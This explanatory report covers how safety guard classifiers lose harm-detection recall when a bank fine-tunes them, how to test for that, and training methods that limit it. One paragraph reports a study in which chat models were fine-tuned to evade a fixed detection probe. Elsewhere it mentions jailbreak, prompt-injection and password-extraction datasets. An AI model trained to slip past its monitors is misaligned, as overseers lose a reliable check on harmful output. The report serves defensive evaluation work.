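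Real updates did far less damage in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The reasoning models' internal states had rotated by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, similar to the simulated change. Yet across all eight successors and two test sets, the probes' AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

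The old threshold held up less well. In the base models, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful. In the reasoning models, they wrongly flagged 38% to 68%. The results also conflict with a claim by Sahoo and colleagues that instruction tuning makes harmful text harder to separate from safe text. In all four chat models Tsatsos tested, a newly trained probe did better than the original probe had done on the base model. Sahoo and colleagues compared a small base model with a much larger instruction-tuned one, so size could explain their result.

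A frozen probe can still fail after a real update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned chat models to avoid detection by a probe, and the models' internal states for harmful answers moved across the probe's fixed boundary. Refitting the probe after updates mattered more than the choice of probe. A bank would not normally train a model to evade its own classifier, but it cannot tell from average confidence whether the classifier still works, so it needs to test the classifier on labelled messages after each update.

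## Why can the operator's own tests miss the loss?

An operator's tests can show that a customized guard has improved even when it has become worse at catching harms outside the local data. This can happen because the test messages usually come from the same source as the training messages, nobody has labelled the harmful messages that the base guard let through, and a random sample contains too few harmful messages to measure recall. Most of the evidence comes from statistical theory, social media moderation and probes on chat models, not from studies of operators' tests.

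### Testing on the same source

If the bank trains on nine tenths of its log and tests on the rest, both parts contain the same kinds of customers, topics and phrasing. A high score shows only that the guard would do well on more messages like these.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a test of this kind can overstate a classifier's ability. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other material that an AI system reads. The classifiers were probes that used a chat model's internal state, not fine-tuned guards.

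Fomin tested the probes in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation, but 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. They misranked 8.8% of pairs of positive and negative examples on the unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation. With three other chat models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

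Six datasets had their own official test sets, which allow a comparison for each.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
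| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Poor calibration probably explains some of the loss. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a threshold of 0.5 suited some much better than others. Each left-out dataset also needs its own probe, so the overall AUC compares scores from different probes, and those scores may fall in different ranges.

Another test is closer to the bank's problem with self-harm. When Fomin left one of the two datasets of direct harmful requests out of training, the probes caught 71% of the requests in that dataset. When both were left out, the probes caught 45%.

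### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Fomin's collection made shortcuts easy to learn because most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign. A probe could label an Enron email benign from its layout alone, whatever the email asked for. The datasets were also easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a mix of labels, so the problem was not limited to single-label datasets.

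To look for shortcuts, Fomin broke the model's internal state into many separate features and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. If *w* is a feature's weight in the full classifier and *w₋ᵢ* its weight with dataset *i* left out, then

retention = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

Retention is the fraction of a feature's weight that remains when one dataset is left out of training, so a feature whose weight falls from 4 to 1 has a retention of 0.25. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 7 had a retention below 0.3, 14 below 0.5, and 28 below 0.7. Of the 14 below 0.5, eight mainly identified a dataset, for example by its email formatting. The other six appeared much more often in malicious prompts, but their weights still depended heavily on which datasets were in the training data. One lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

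Seven standard fixes did little. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and training the classifier to ignore differences between datasets. The best result came from deleting 22 shortcut features in another chat model, Gemma 3 27B, which raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions in Llama's internal state that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, probably because some of those directions also help identify malicious prompts.

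Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give more direct evidence of what probes learn. They trained each probe on ordinary instructions and one set of harmful questions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but they caught 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two datasets not used in training. Simple classifiers that count words did nearly as well as the probes on prompts from the training sources.

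Wang and colleagues then made harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers also rephrased some of these, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes had apparently learned the wording of harmful prompts in the training data more than their meaning.

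The bank's log resembles this training data. Its safe messages come from ordinary chats, and its harmful ones may come mostly from a few fraud schemes. Shortcuts such as treating "my card" as a sign of safety would raise a guard's score on a test from the same log. A base guard starts with broad safety training that these probes lacked, so it would probably lose less.

### Missing labels

The bank's staff review only flagged messages, so the 100 harmful messages that the base guard missed appear in the log as safe. According to this log, the guard caught 900 of 900 harmful messages, so its measured recall is 100% instead of the true 90%.

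These labels could also lead the bank to choose the worse of two customized guards.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 900 messages labelled harmful | 880 | 890 |
| Caught, of the 100 harmful messages logged as safe | 60 | 0 |
| Recall according to the log | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| True recall | 94% | 89% |

The log counts guard A's 60 extra catches as false alarms. Training on the same labels also favours a guard like B.

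*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge grants release, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. The paper's solution relies on differences between decision-makers, such as some judges releasing more defendants than others. A bank with one guard and one threshold has no such differences to use.

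Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a diagnostic test's measured accuracy can be misleading if only selected patients receive the definitive test. If doctors gave the definitive test only to patients who tested positive on the first, they would never find the patients the first test missed.

Reweighting does not help with topics missing from the log or with messages that have no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that selective labels usually leave some cases with no chance of being labeled. To fill this gap, the bank has to send some unflagged messages to reviewers at random.

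Results from Bluesky show how much such a sample can reveal. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,000 posts that the moderation service had labelled and agreed that 83.7% were unsafe. They then reviewed 1,000 random posts and found 27 unsafe ones. The service had labelled only six of those 27, a recall of 22%.

There were so few unsafe posts that the 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from about 11% to 41%. The recall figure also includes harms that Bluesky leaves mostly to human moderators. Bluesky caught six of the ten posts with harms that it usually detects automatically.

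Reports from users or staff can show that recall is too low, but they cannot measure it. If the guard caught T harmful messages and reviewers confirm C reported misses, it missed at least C, so its recall is at most T / (T + C). If the bank's guard caught 900 harmful messages and reviewers confirm 25 misses, its recall is at most 900 / 925, or 97.3%. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, derives this limit.

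Because people report some harms far more often than others, this limit is loose, but it holds as long as reviewers apply the same rules to the same evidence that the guard had. A message that looks harmful only because an account was later emptied would not count as a miss. Fraudsters are also unlikely to report their own messages, so the bank may confirm few misses.

### How many messages a recall test needs

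Only harmful messages provide information about recall, so the required sample grows as harm becomes rarer. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random messages is proportional to R(1 − R) / (w² × prevalence), where R is the recall and w the margin of error. For 95% confidence, the approximate number is

messages = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / (w² × prevalence)

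To measure a recall of 90% to within five percentage points, the bank needs 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 harmful messages. The table shows how many randomly chosen messages it would have to label to find that many. The hours are based on labelling 600 messages an hour, the rate that *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) reports for Reddit comments.

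| Prevalence | Random messages | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, all harms at the bank | 13,800 | 23 |
| 0.2%, roughly the rate found in Chunghwa Telecom's chatbot log | 69,000 | 115 |
| 0.09%, self-harm in OpenAI's traffic | 154,000 | 256 |

Overall accuracy is much easier to measure than recall. The base guard is right on 97.9% of the bank's messages, and a random sample of about 780 would estimate that to within one percentage point, but it would contain only about eight harmful messages. Accuracy is also a poor guide to recall when harm is rare. Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter for toxic comments that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of them.

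### Sampling by score

The bank can label fewer messages by sampling more heavily where it expects misses. Wei and colleagues recommend sorting unflagged messages into bands by a classifier's score, labelling a random sample from each band, and weighting each band's results by its size. If reviewers label one in 15 messages in a band, each harmful message they find there counts as 15.

This example assumes that the bank's 100 missed messages mostly have middling scores.

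| Score | Messages | Labelled | Harmful messages found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and over (flagged) | 2,880 | 2,880 | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 6,120 | 1,224 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Under 0.05 | 90,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 15 | 15 |

The estimated recall is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Without the weights, it would be 900 / 966, or 93%. Reviewers label 8,224 unflagged messages, and the margin of error is about three percentage points. A plain random sample of unflagged messages would have to be nearly three times as large to give the same margin.

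The estimated recall still depends partly on chance in the lowest band. It would be 91.4% if the 6,000 messages there happened to contain no harmful ones, and 88.7% if they contained two.

To minimise the error for a given number of labels, the sample size for each band should be proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of messages in the band and p is the share that are harmful. The bank doesn't know p, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from each band. In a simulation with toxic comments, their method needed about 940 labels, compared with 2,247 for random sampling. On six Reddit communities, it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels. A poor classifier makes the bands less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels.

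Marchant and Rubinstein's method also updates the chance of selecting each message as labels arrive, and corrects for the unequal chances with importance weights.

The lowest band needs some labels even though most of its messages are safe. Singh and colleagues searched for images similar to ones Bluesky had caught, and found 36 unsafe images that it had missed. Of these, 22 had scores not far below a threshold. The other 14 were not close to a threshold on any score that Bluesky's rules use, so checking only near misses would not have found them.

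### A test plan

A larger local sample cannot measure recall on a harm that never appears in it. The bank therefore needs several test sets and should run both the base guard and the customized guard on each.

| Test set | Contents | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Local sample | Recent messages, sampled by score band and absent from training | False alarms and misses on ordinary traffic |
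| Original benchmarks | Public tests on which the developer reported results | Loss of the base guard's general ability |
| Held-out sources | A channel, time period or outside dataset that the bank left out of training | Shortcuts |
| Harms absent locally | About 138 messages for each harm, in several styles | Forgotten harms |
| Reworded copies | New wordings and disguised versions of harmful messages, plus harmless messages with similar phrasing | Dependence on particular words or formats |

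The quickest way to compare the two guards on the local sample is to label only the messages on which they disagree, since messages that both flag or both pass don't affect the difference in how many harmful messages they catch. Suppose the base guard alone flags 1,300 messages, 60 of them harmful, and the customized guard alone flags 200, 20 of them harmful. The customized guard then catches 40 fewer harmful messages, which lowers recall by four percentage points if the sample contains about 1,000 harmful messages.

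To test the guard on a held-out source, the bank could train a trial version without messages from its mobile app and then test it on those messages. Doing this for every source requires a separate round of fine-tuning for each, which takes far more computation than retraining Fomin's probes. Tests on outside datasets need less because the bank can run them directly on the finished guard. However, the results depend on which datasets the bank chooses, and may be better or worse than on its future traffic.

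The bank should include harms that it has never seen. If a random sample of 10,000 messages contains none about self-harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30 messages in every 100,000. (At that rate, the chance of finding none in the sample is 0.9997¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 5%.)

The bank also has to compare the guards at the same false positive rate, for example by setting each guard's threshold to flag 2% of safe local messages. If the customized guard's recall on self-harm is still lower, changing its threshold cannot restore the lost recall without causing more false alarms.

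In Fomin's results, the probe caught 71% of jailbreaks at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 49% for Prompt Guard 2, Meta's jailbreak detector. But the probe flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.4%. When the probe's threshold was raised so that it also flagged 0.4% of benign prompts, it caught 20% of jailbreaks.

Testing both guards on the same harmful messages makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, of 138 self-harm messages, the base guard alone catches 18 and the customized guard alone catches four. Recall has fallen by 14 / 138, or about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. The bank should run these tests before it switches guards, since the monitor that Priye and colleagues tested was slow to detect small shifts.

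### When nobody may read the messages

Privacy rules may prevent the bank from labelling any customer messages. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether another model could predict a guard's errors in this situation. This model receives a message and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. The researchers used 13 public datasets and tested each predictor on a dataset left out of its training data or examples.

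The best predictors used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with written instructions and ten labelled examples.

| Guard | Harmful inputs missed | Guard's accuracy | Best predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion parameters) | 59% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 46% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20 billion) | 49% | 69% | 83% |

The guards' high miss rates may partly reflect the datasets, several of which contain prompt injections rather than ordinary harmful requests.

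A predictor of this kind is effectively another guard, because reversing every verdict it marks as wrong produces new verdicts that are as accurate as the predictor. The gain of about 26 percentage points for Granite Guardian therefore shows that GPT-5.4 classified these datasets better than a much smaller guard did. At the bank, the base guard is right 97.9% of the time, so a predictor with 84% accuracy would do worse than assuming the guard is always right.

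The predictions were more useful for ranking verdicts than for estimating how often the guard was right. Smaller models that gave probabilities had an expected calibration error of at least 20.6%. But the best of them could accept 24% to 36% of each guard's verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, by keeping only the verdicts with the highest predicted chance of being right. Without the ranking, the error rates were 33% to 44%.

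Faulkner and colleagues also tested a stricter form of privacy, in which the predictor receives only a noisy numerical representation of the message. Its accuracy ranged from 0.5 points below to 3.1 points above the accuracy of always trusting the guard. If the bank's rules allow a model to read the messages and staff to review a small sample, the bank could use the predictor's scores to define the sampling bands. Prediction errors would then require extra labelling but would not bias the recall estimate.

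## Which training methods limit the loss?

Replay, which mixes examples of the original task into the local training data, is the best-supported method for limiting a guard's losses. Adapters, low learning rates and weight averaging require fewer resources, but most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of model. None of the experiments below recreated the bank's situation, in which nearly all the training messages are safe and some harms never appear.

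### Replay

In the example with three features, the self-harm score fell because the log contained no self-harm messages, so training produced no gradient to keep the score high. Adding such messages to the training data provides that gradient.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that general language models forgot much less when 1% of the training mix was text replayed from their original training.

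Adding 1% probably isn't enough for a guard. For the bank's 10,000 labelled messages, that is about 100 extra messages. If half were harmful and covered 15 kinds of harm, each kind would get about three examples. The same paper found that variety matters too, because a model can overfit to a small replay set.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that replay significantly reduced forgetting of general text. But in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), replay alone had little effect in models with 1 billion parameters.

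The way a model learns from the replayed examples matters as well as their number. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. For each task, they mixed 500 safety examples with 5,000 task examples. Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The loss had three parts:

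loss = task loss + β × (loss on the supplied answers) + α × (squared difference from the base model's outputs)

Setting β to 1 and α to 0 trains the model to reproduce the supplied answers. Setting β to 0 and α to 1 trains it to keep the base model's raw outputs on the same examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how Mistral 7B changed from its state before any fine-tuning.

| Replay method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
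|---|---|---|
| Supplied answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Matching the base model's outputs | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Training on supplied answers made Mistral refuse far more requests of both kinds, while matching kept it close to its original behaviour. The same was true of Llama 3 8B. Without replay, both models answered more harmful requests than before.

A guard could drift in the same way if most of its replay examples were harmful. Suppose the bank adds 1,000 replay messages, 700 of them harmful, to 10,000 local messages, 100 of them harmful. The harmful share of the training data rises from 1% to 7.3%, and the odds of harm rise almost eightfold. The bank would then have to correct the scores for prevalence or set a new threshold.

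Matching could suit a guard well because it needs no new labels. The bank would run the base guard on varied messages, store its scores, and penalise the customized guard for departing from them. But this also preserves the base guard's mistakes, so the bank should leave out messages it wants the guard to treat differently, such as questions about forgotten PINs.

### Replay in a production guard

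The best evidence from a guard comes from Sangfor, which retrains its guard on all its earlier data at each update. Ming and colleagues describe how, for each new threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples and the current guard labels each one eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or labels with an average confidence of 80% or less, along with a sample of the easy ones.

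Including some easy examples improved the results of the update on gambling. Training on only the hard ones gave an F1 of 90.1% and a false positive rate of 8.8% on gambling messages, compared with 98.6% and 1.5% when some easy ones were included. A bank that fine-tunes only on its staff's corrections would be training on hard examples alone.

A typical update takes 16 hours, including two hours of staff time and six hours of training on eight high-end graphics processors. Sangfor releases an update only if F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on each earlier threat. The bank could adopt a similar rule, but it would limit losses only on the harms the bank tests for.

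### When the original data is unavailable

Developers often keep a guard's training data private. For general language models, researchers have tried replacing the original training data with text generated by the model itself. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) has the model generate text without a prompt, then mixes that text into the fine-tuning data. This worked better than replaying real pretraining data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) instead reconstructs the kind of instructions and answers the model was probably trained on.

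A guard is a poor source of such text because its developer trained it to produce verdicts, not customers' messages. The bank could have another language model write messages about each missing harm, or take them from public safety datasets. It could then use the base guard's scores or human labels as targets. The model writing the messages may refuse to produce harmful examples. Ming and colleagues used three models partly for this reason, and Pham and colleagues used a model without the usual safety restrictions.

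The bank also needs to keep some of these sources out of the replay data, so that it can use them as held-out tests.

### Adapters, frozen layers and learning rates

In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues reported that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced that result when it used only the learning rate that was best for the new task. When it also considered lower learning rates, full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA. Some of LoRA's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with full fine-tuning at too high a learning rate.

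Other recent experiments still support using adapters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in sequence. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but average accuracy at the end was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

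A guard can lose abilities even when it is fine-tuned with an adapter. Hossain and colleagues used small, rank-8 adapters in their experiment, and Granite Guardian still stopped refusing harmful prompts. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found substantial forgetting with ordinary LoRA, and recovered about four percentage points with a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation.

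Training settings can matter more than the choice of an adapter. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned search models and found that aggressive LoRA training consistently reduced performance. A rank-8 adapter with a learning rate of 0.000005 preserved performance on real data and kept most of the gains on the new data. Hossain and colleagues used the same rank but a learning rate four times as high, though the models and tasks differ too much to show that the higher rate caused the damage.

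Only Yang and colleagues directly compared adapters with full fine-tuning on a guard. Their small guard did better on ordinary prompts when trained with an adapter, but it learned slightly less. It caught 90% of the test prompts for one type of attack, while the fully fine-tuned guard caught them all. However, their updates pushed the guard toward flagging everything, whereas the bank's mostly safe data pushes a guard toward flagging less.

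Freezing most layers also limits how much the guard can change. In image experiments by Kumar and colleagues, training the output layer before the other weights gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar data. But if the bank trained a new output layer only on local messages, that layer would still have no examples of self-harm to learn from, so it might fail to flag self-harm even if the frozen layers represented it well.

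### Averaging the weights

An operator can also undo part of the customization after training. Let θ₀ be the base guard's weights and θ₁ the customized guard's. The averaged guard has weights

θ = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

Setting λ = 0 gives the base guard, λ = 1 gives the customized guard, and λ = 0.5 puts each weight halfway between the two. The formula is the single-task case of a more general one in *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026), which adds up the changes from several fine-tuned models. For a LoRA adapter, averaging means multiplying the adapter's contribution by λ. The averaged guard is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original.

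In the guard with three features, the self-harm message has log-odds of 1 under the base guard and −2 under the customized one. Halfway between the two (λ = 0.5), its log-odds are −0.5 and its score is 0.38, still below a threshold of 0.5. A quarter of the way from the base guard to the customized one (λ = 0.25), its score is 0.56 and the guard flags it. The fraud message scores 0.88 at every λ.

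In this simple guard, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the log-odds. That isn't true of a large network, where the averaged weights could perform worse than both originals. *Dual-Tuned Experts* links successful averaging to flat regions of the loss, where moving between two sets of weights raises the loss only slightly.

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues developed this kind of averaging for image models in 2022 and called it WiSE-FT. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) applied the idea to chat models and restored safety without extra safety data. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) merges guard models for different tasks, using plain averaging and more complex methods, and searches for the best mixture. It does not aim to restore what a single guard lost during fine-tuning.

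To choose λ, the bank needs test data that includes the harms missing from its log, so that it can measure how well the guard still detects them at each value. If it tests only on local traffic, it will probably choose a value close to 1, because the customized guard does best on that traffic.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, may cause less forgetting than supervised training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

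The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs had moved from the base model's on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P_base(y) × log[P_base(y) / P_new(y)]

The sum runs over the possible outputs *y*, and the researchers average the result over messages. The divergence is zero if a guard's "unsafe" score for a message doesn't change. If the score falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the divergence is 0.10 × log(10) + 0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.99), or about 0.14.

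In a small image classifier, this measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. In the language models it explained 71%. The bank could use it as a warning sign on unlabeled local traffic, but would still need to test the missing harms directly.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the image classifier with supervised learning on correct labels that they constructed to stay as close as possible to the base model's outputs. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning was not essential to the result.

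The benefit may be smaller for guards, which usually have only one correct label for each message. The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so training could settle on the correct answer closest to the old output. A guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict has more possible correct outputs, because different reasoning can lead to the same label.

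Reinforcement learning can also be slow to teach a new rule. If the base guard labels a request for investment advice "unsafe" only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts produces the label the bank wants is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so most of the time there is no correct answer to reward. In the image experiment by Piao and colleagues, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities but barely improved accuracy on the policy that allowed everything.

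When supervised training falls short, Sangfor adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalizes missed harm more than false alarms. This stage adds about eight hours to an update. In the round on role-play attacks, it raised F1 on those attacks from 93.5% to 98.4% and improved results on all four earlier threats. But F1 fell from 73.2% to 68.7% on requests disguised as mathematics, which the guard had not yet been trained on.

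### Penalties on internal change

Hossain and colleagues tried to preserve the way a guard represents harm internally. Before fine-tuning, they ran the base guard on a set of harmful and harmless prompts, called probes, and identified 32 directions in the internal state of each selected layer that captured most of the variation within and between the two groups. During fine-tuning, they penalised movement along those directions:

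total loss = task loss + λ × average over probes of Σⱼ (wⱼ × mⱼ)²

Here mⱼ is how far the internal state has moved along direction *j*, and wⱼ is that direction's weight. The sum covers all the selected layers. A movement of 2 adds 9 to the penalty if wⱼ is 1.5, but only 1 if wⱼ is 0.5. Training raises λ when the task and the penalty would move the model's weights in opposite directions, and lowers it when they would move them in the same direction.

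Unlike elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the model's weights, this method penalises changes to the model's internal states, so it works with adapters. Hossain and colleagues call the weights wⱼ Fisher information, but they calculate them from the average squared size of the internal state along each direction, which measures how active a direction is rather than how strongly the verdict depends on it.

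Granite Guardian refused 75% of the 20 harmful prompts after fine-tuning with the penalty and none after fine-tuning without it. Refusals rose less for the other two guards, from 15% to 25% for Llama Guard and from 5% to 20% for WildGuard. WildGuard's attack success rate fell from 17.1% to 3.6%, below the 9.2% it had before any fine-tuning.

These tests have the same weakness as the ones that showed the damage, because they score the text the guards wrote and not their labels. The results also don't include a false positive rate, so some of the improvement could come from the guards refusing more of everything.

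The penalty protects only what the probes cover. Hossain and colleagues used 38 different harmful prompts as probes, mainly about violence, cybercrime, fraud, drugs and harassment. On physical harm, WildGuard's attack success rate was zero before and after ordinary fine-tuning, but 10% with the penalty. They attribute the increase to a lack of probes about physical harm and recommend choosing probes for each category. The increase may be only one prompt in ten, so it could be chance, but the concern is reasonable. Their list of topics does not include self-harm, the category that the bank most needs to protect.

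### Several versions of the same case

UniGuard shows that a small safety classifier can learn new tasks with little loss on the old ones. Pham and colleagues started with 1,000 public safety cases and rewrote each in several formats, including conversations and records of AI agents using tools. They retrained all the weights of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on the resulting 8,482 examples.

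Average F1 rose from 23.6% to 68.7% on three new tasks, which involved judging agents' actions and applying policies supplied with the input. On eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, no F1 score changed by much more than one point.

The overlap between the training and test sources probably explains some of this stability, since it acted as replay. But F1 also changed little on the two test datasets outside the overlap, from 78.8% to 78.1% on OpenAI's prompts and from 65.5% to 65.7% on SafeRLHF. The training data was also much more varied than a bank's log. UniGuard had to learn new formats for familiar harms, which is easier than retaining harms that the new data lacks.

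The training made two additions to the ordinary classification loss. One is a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal states for different versions of the same case and pushes apart those for different cases. Removing it lowered average F1 on the new tasks by 20.5 points.

The other addition is a calibration loss, which compares the guard's confidence in one version of a case with the average probability that it gives the correct label on the other versions. A guard with a confidence of 0.95 and an average of 0.60 is overconfident. The loss ignores gaps of up to 0.05 and penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence. The table shows the expected calibration error on the new tasks.

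| Calibration method | Agent records (ATBench) | Agent policies (PolicyGuardBench) | Custom policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Thermometer, which predicts a temperature for each task | 9.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Calibration loss during training | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

Adding the calibration loss barely changed F1 when the contrastive loss was also present, but it lowered average F1 by 7.5 points when the contrastive loss was absent.

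### A specialist for each domain

To cover a new harm, an operator can add another guard and leave the existing ones unchanged. RouteGuard, by Mo and colleagues, has five specialist guards of 0.6 billion parameters each, covering agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A separate model, the router, reads each message and sends it to one or more specialists, or to none if it looks safe. The system flags the message if any of the chosen specialists finds a violation.

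RouteGuard was barely better than a single fine-tuned guard at telling safe messages from unsafe ones in familiar data, but it was more clearly better at naming the type of harm in unfamiliar data.

| System | F1, familiar sources | F1, unfamiliar sources | F1 for naming the harm, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5% | 66.1% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3% | 36.9% | 23.1% |
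| RouteGuard with an 8B router | 91.5% | 66.3% | 53.0% |

When Mo and colleagues added domains one at a time, RouteGuard kept more of its ability to name harms than a single guard fine-tuned on each domain in turn. RouteGuard's specialists for earlier domains could not lose what they had learned because their weights stayed frozen.

The router can still forget. If it stops sending self-harm messages to the right specialist, the system will miss them even though the specialist would have caught them. Mo and colleagues therefore retrained the router on 20% of the data from all domains each time they added a new domain. RouteGuard reduces the amount of old data needed for retraining, but an operator with none of that data could not update it this way.

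### Running both guards

The bank could keep the base guard, run the customized guard alongside it, and flag a message if either guard does. The combined system would catch everything that the base guard catches, so it could not lose recall on any harm. It would also raise every false alarm that the base guard raises. For any group of messages,

flagged by either = flagged by base + flagged by customized − flagged by both

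Suppose the original guard catches 900 of the bank's 1,000 harmful messages and raises 1,980 false alarms, while the customized guard catches 940 and raises 495. Of these, 880 harmful messages and 400 false alarms are common to both guards. If the bank flags every message that either guard flags, it catches 900 + 940 − 880 = 960 harmful messages and raises 1,980 + 495 − 400 = 2,075 false alarms. Switching to the customized guard removes 1,485 false alarms, but running both guards raises 95 more than the original guard alone.

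Raising the base guard's threshold achieves part of the reduction in false alarms. In the table, the higher threshold halves the base guard's false alarms to 990, and the customized guard also flags 290 of these. The last column uses a separate test of 138 self-harm messages.

| System | Recall, local traffic | False alarms | Precision | Recall, self-harm test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base guard | 90% | 1,980 | 31% | 80% |
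| Customized guard | 94% | 495 | 66% | 70% |
| Either guard | 96% | 2,075 | 32% | 83% |
| Either guard, with a higher threshold for the base guard | 95% | 1,195 | 44% | 77% |

Even with the higher threshold, 700 of the 1,485 avoided false alarms return, or nearly half. The higher threshold also loses some of the recovered recall on self-harm. All these figures are invented, and the bank would have to measure how much its own two guards' errors overlap. Assuming the errors are independent would overstate the combined recall, because one guard is a modified copy of the other and they will often miss the same messages.

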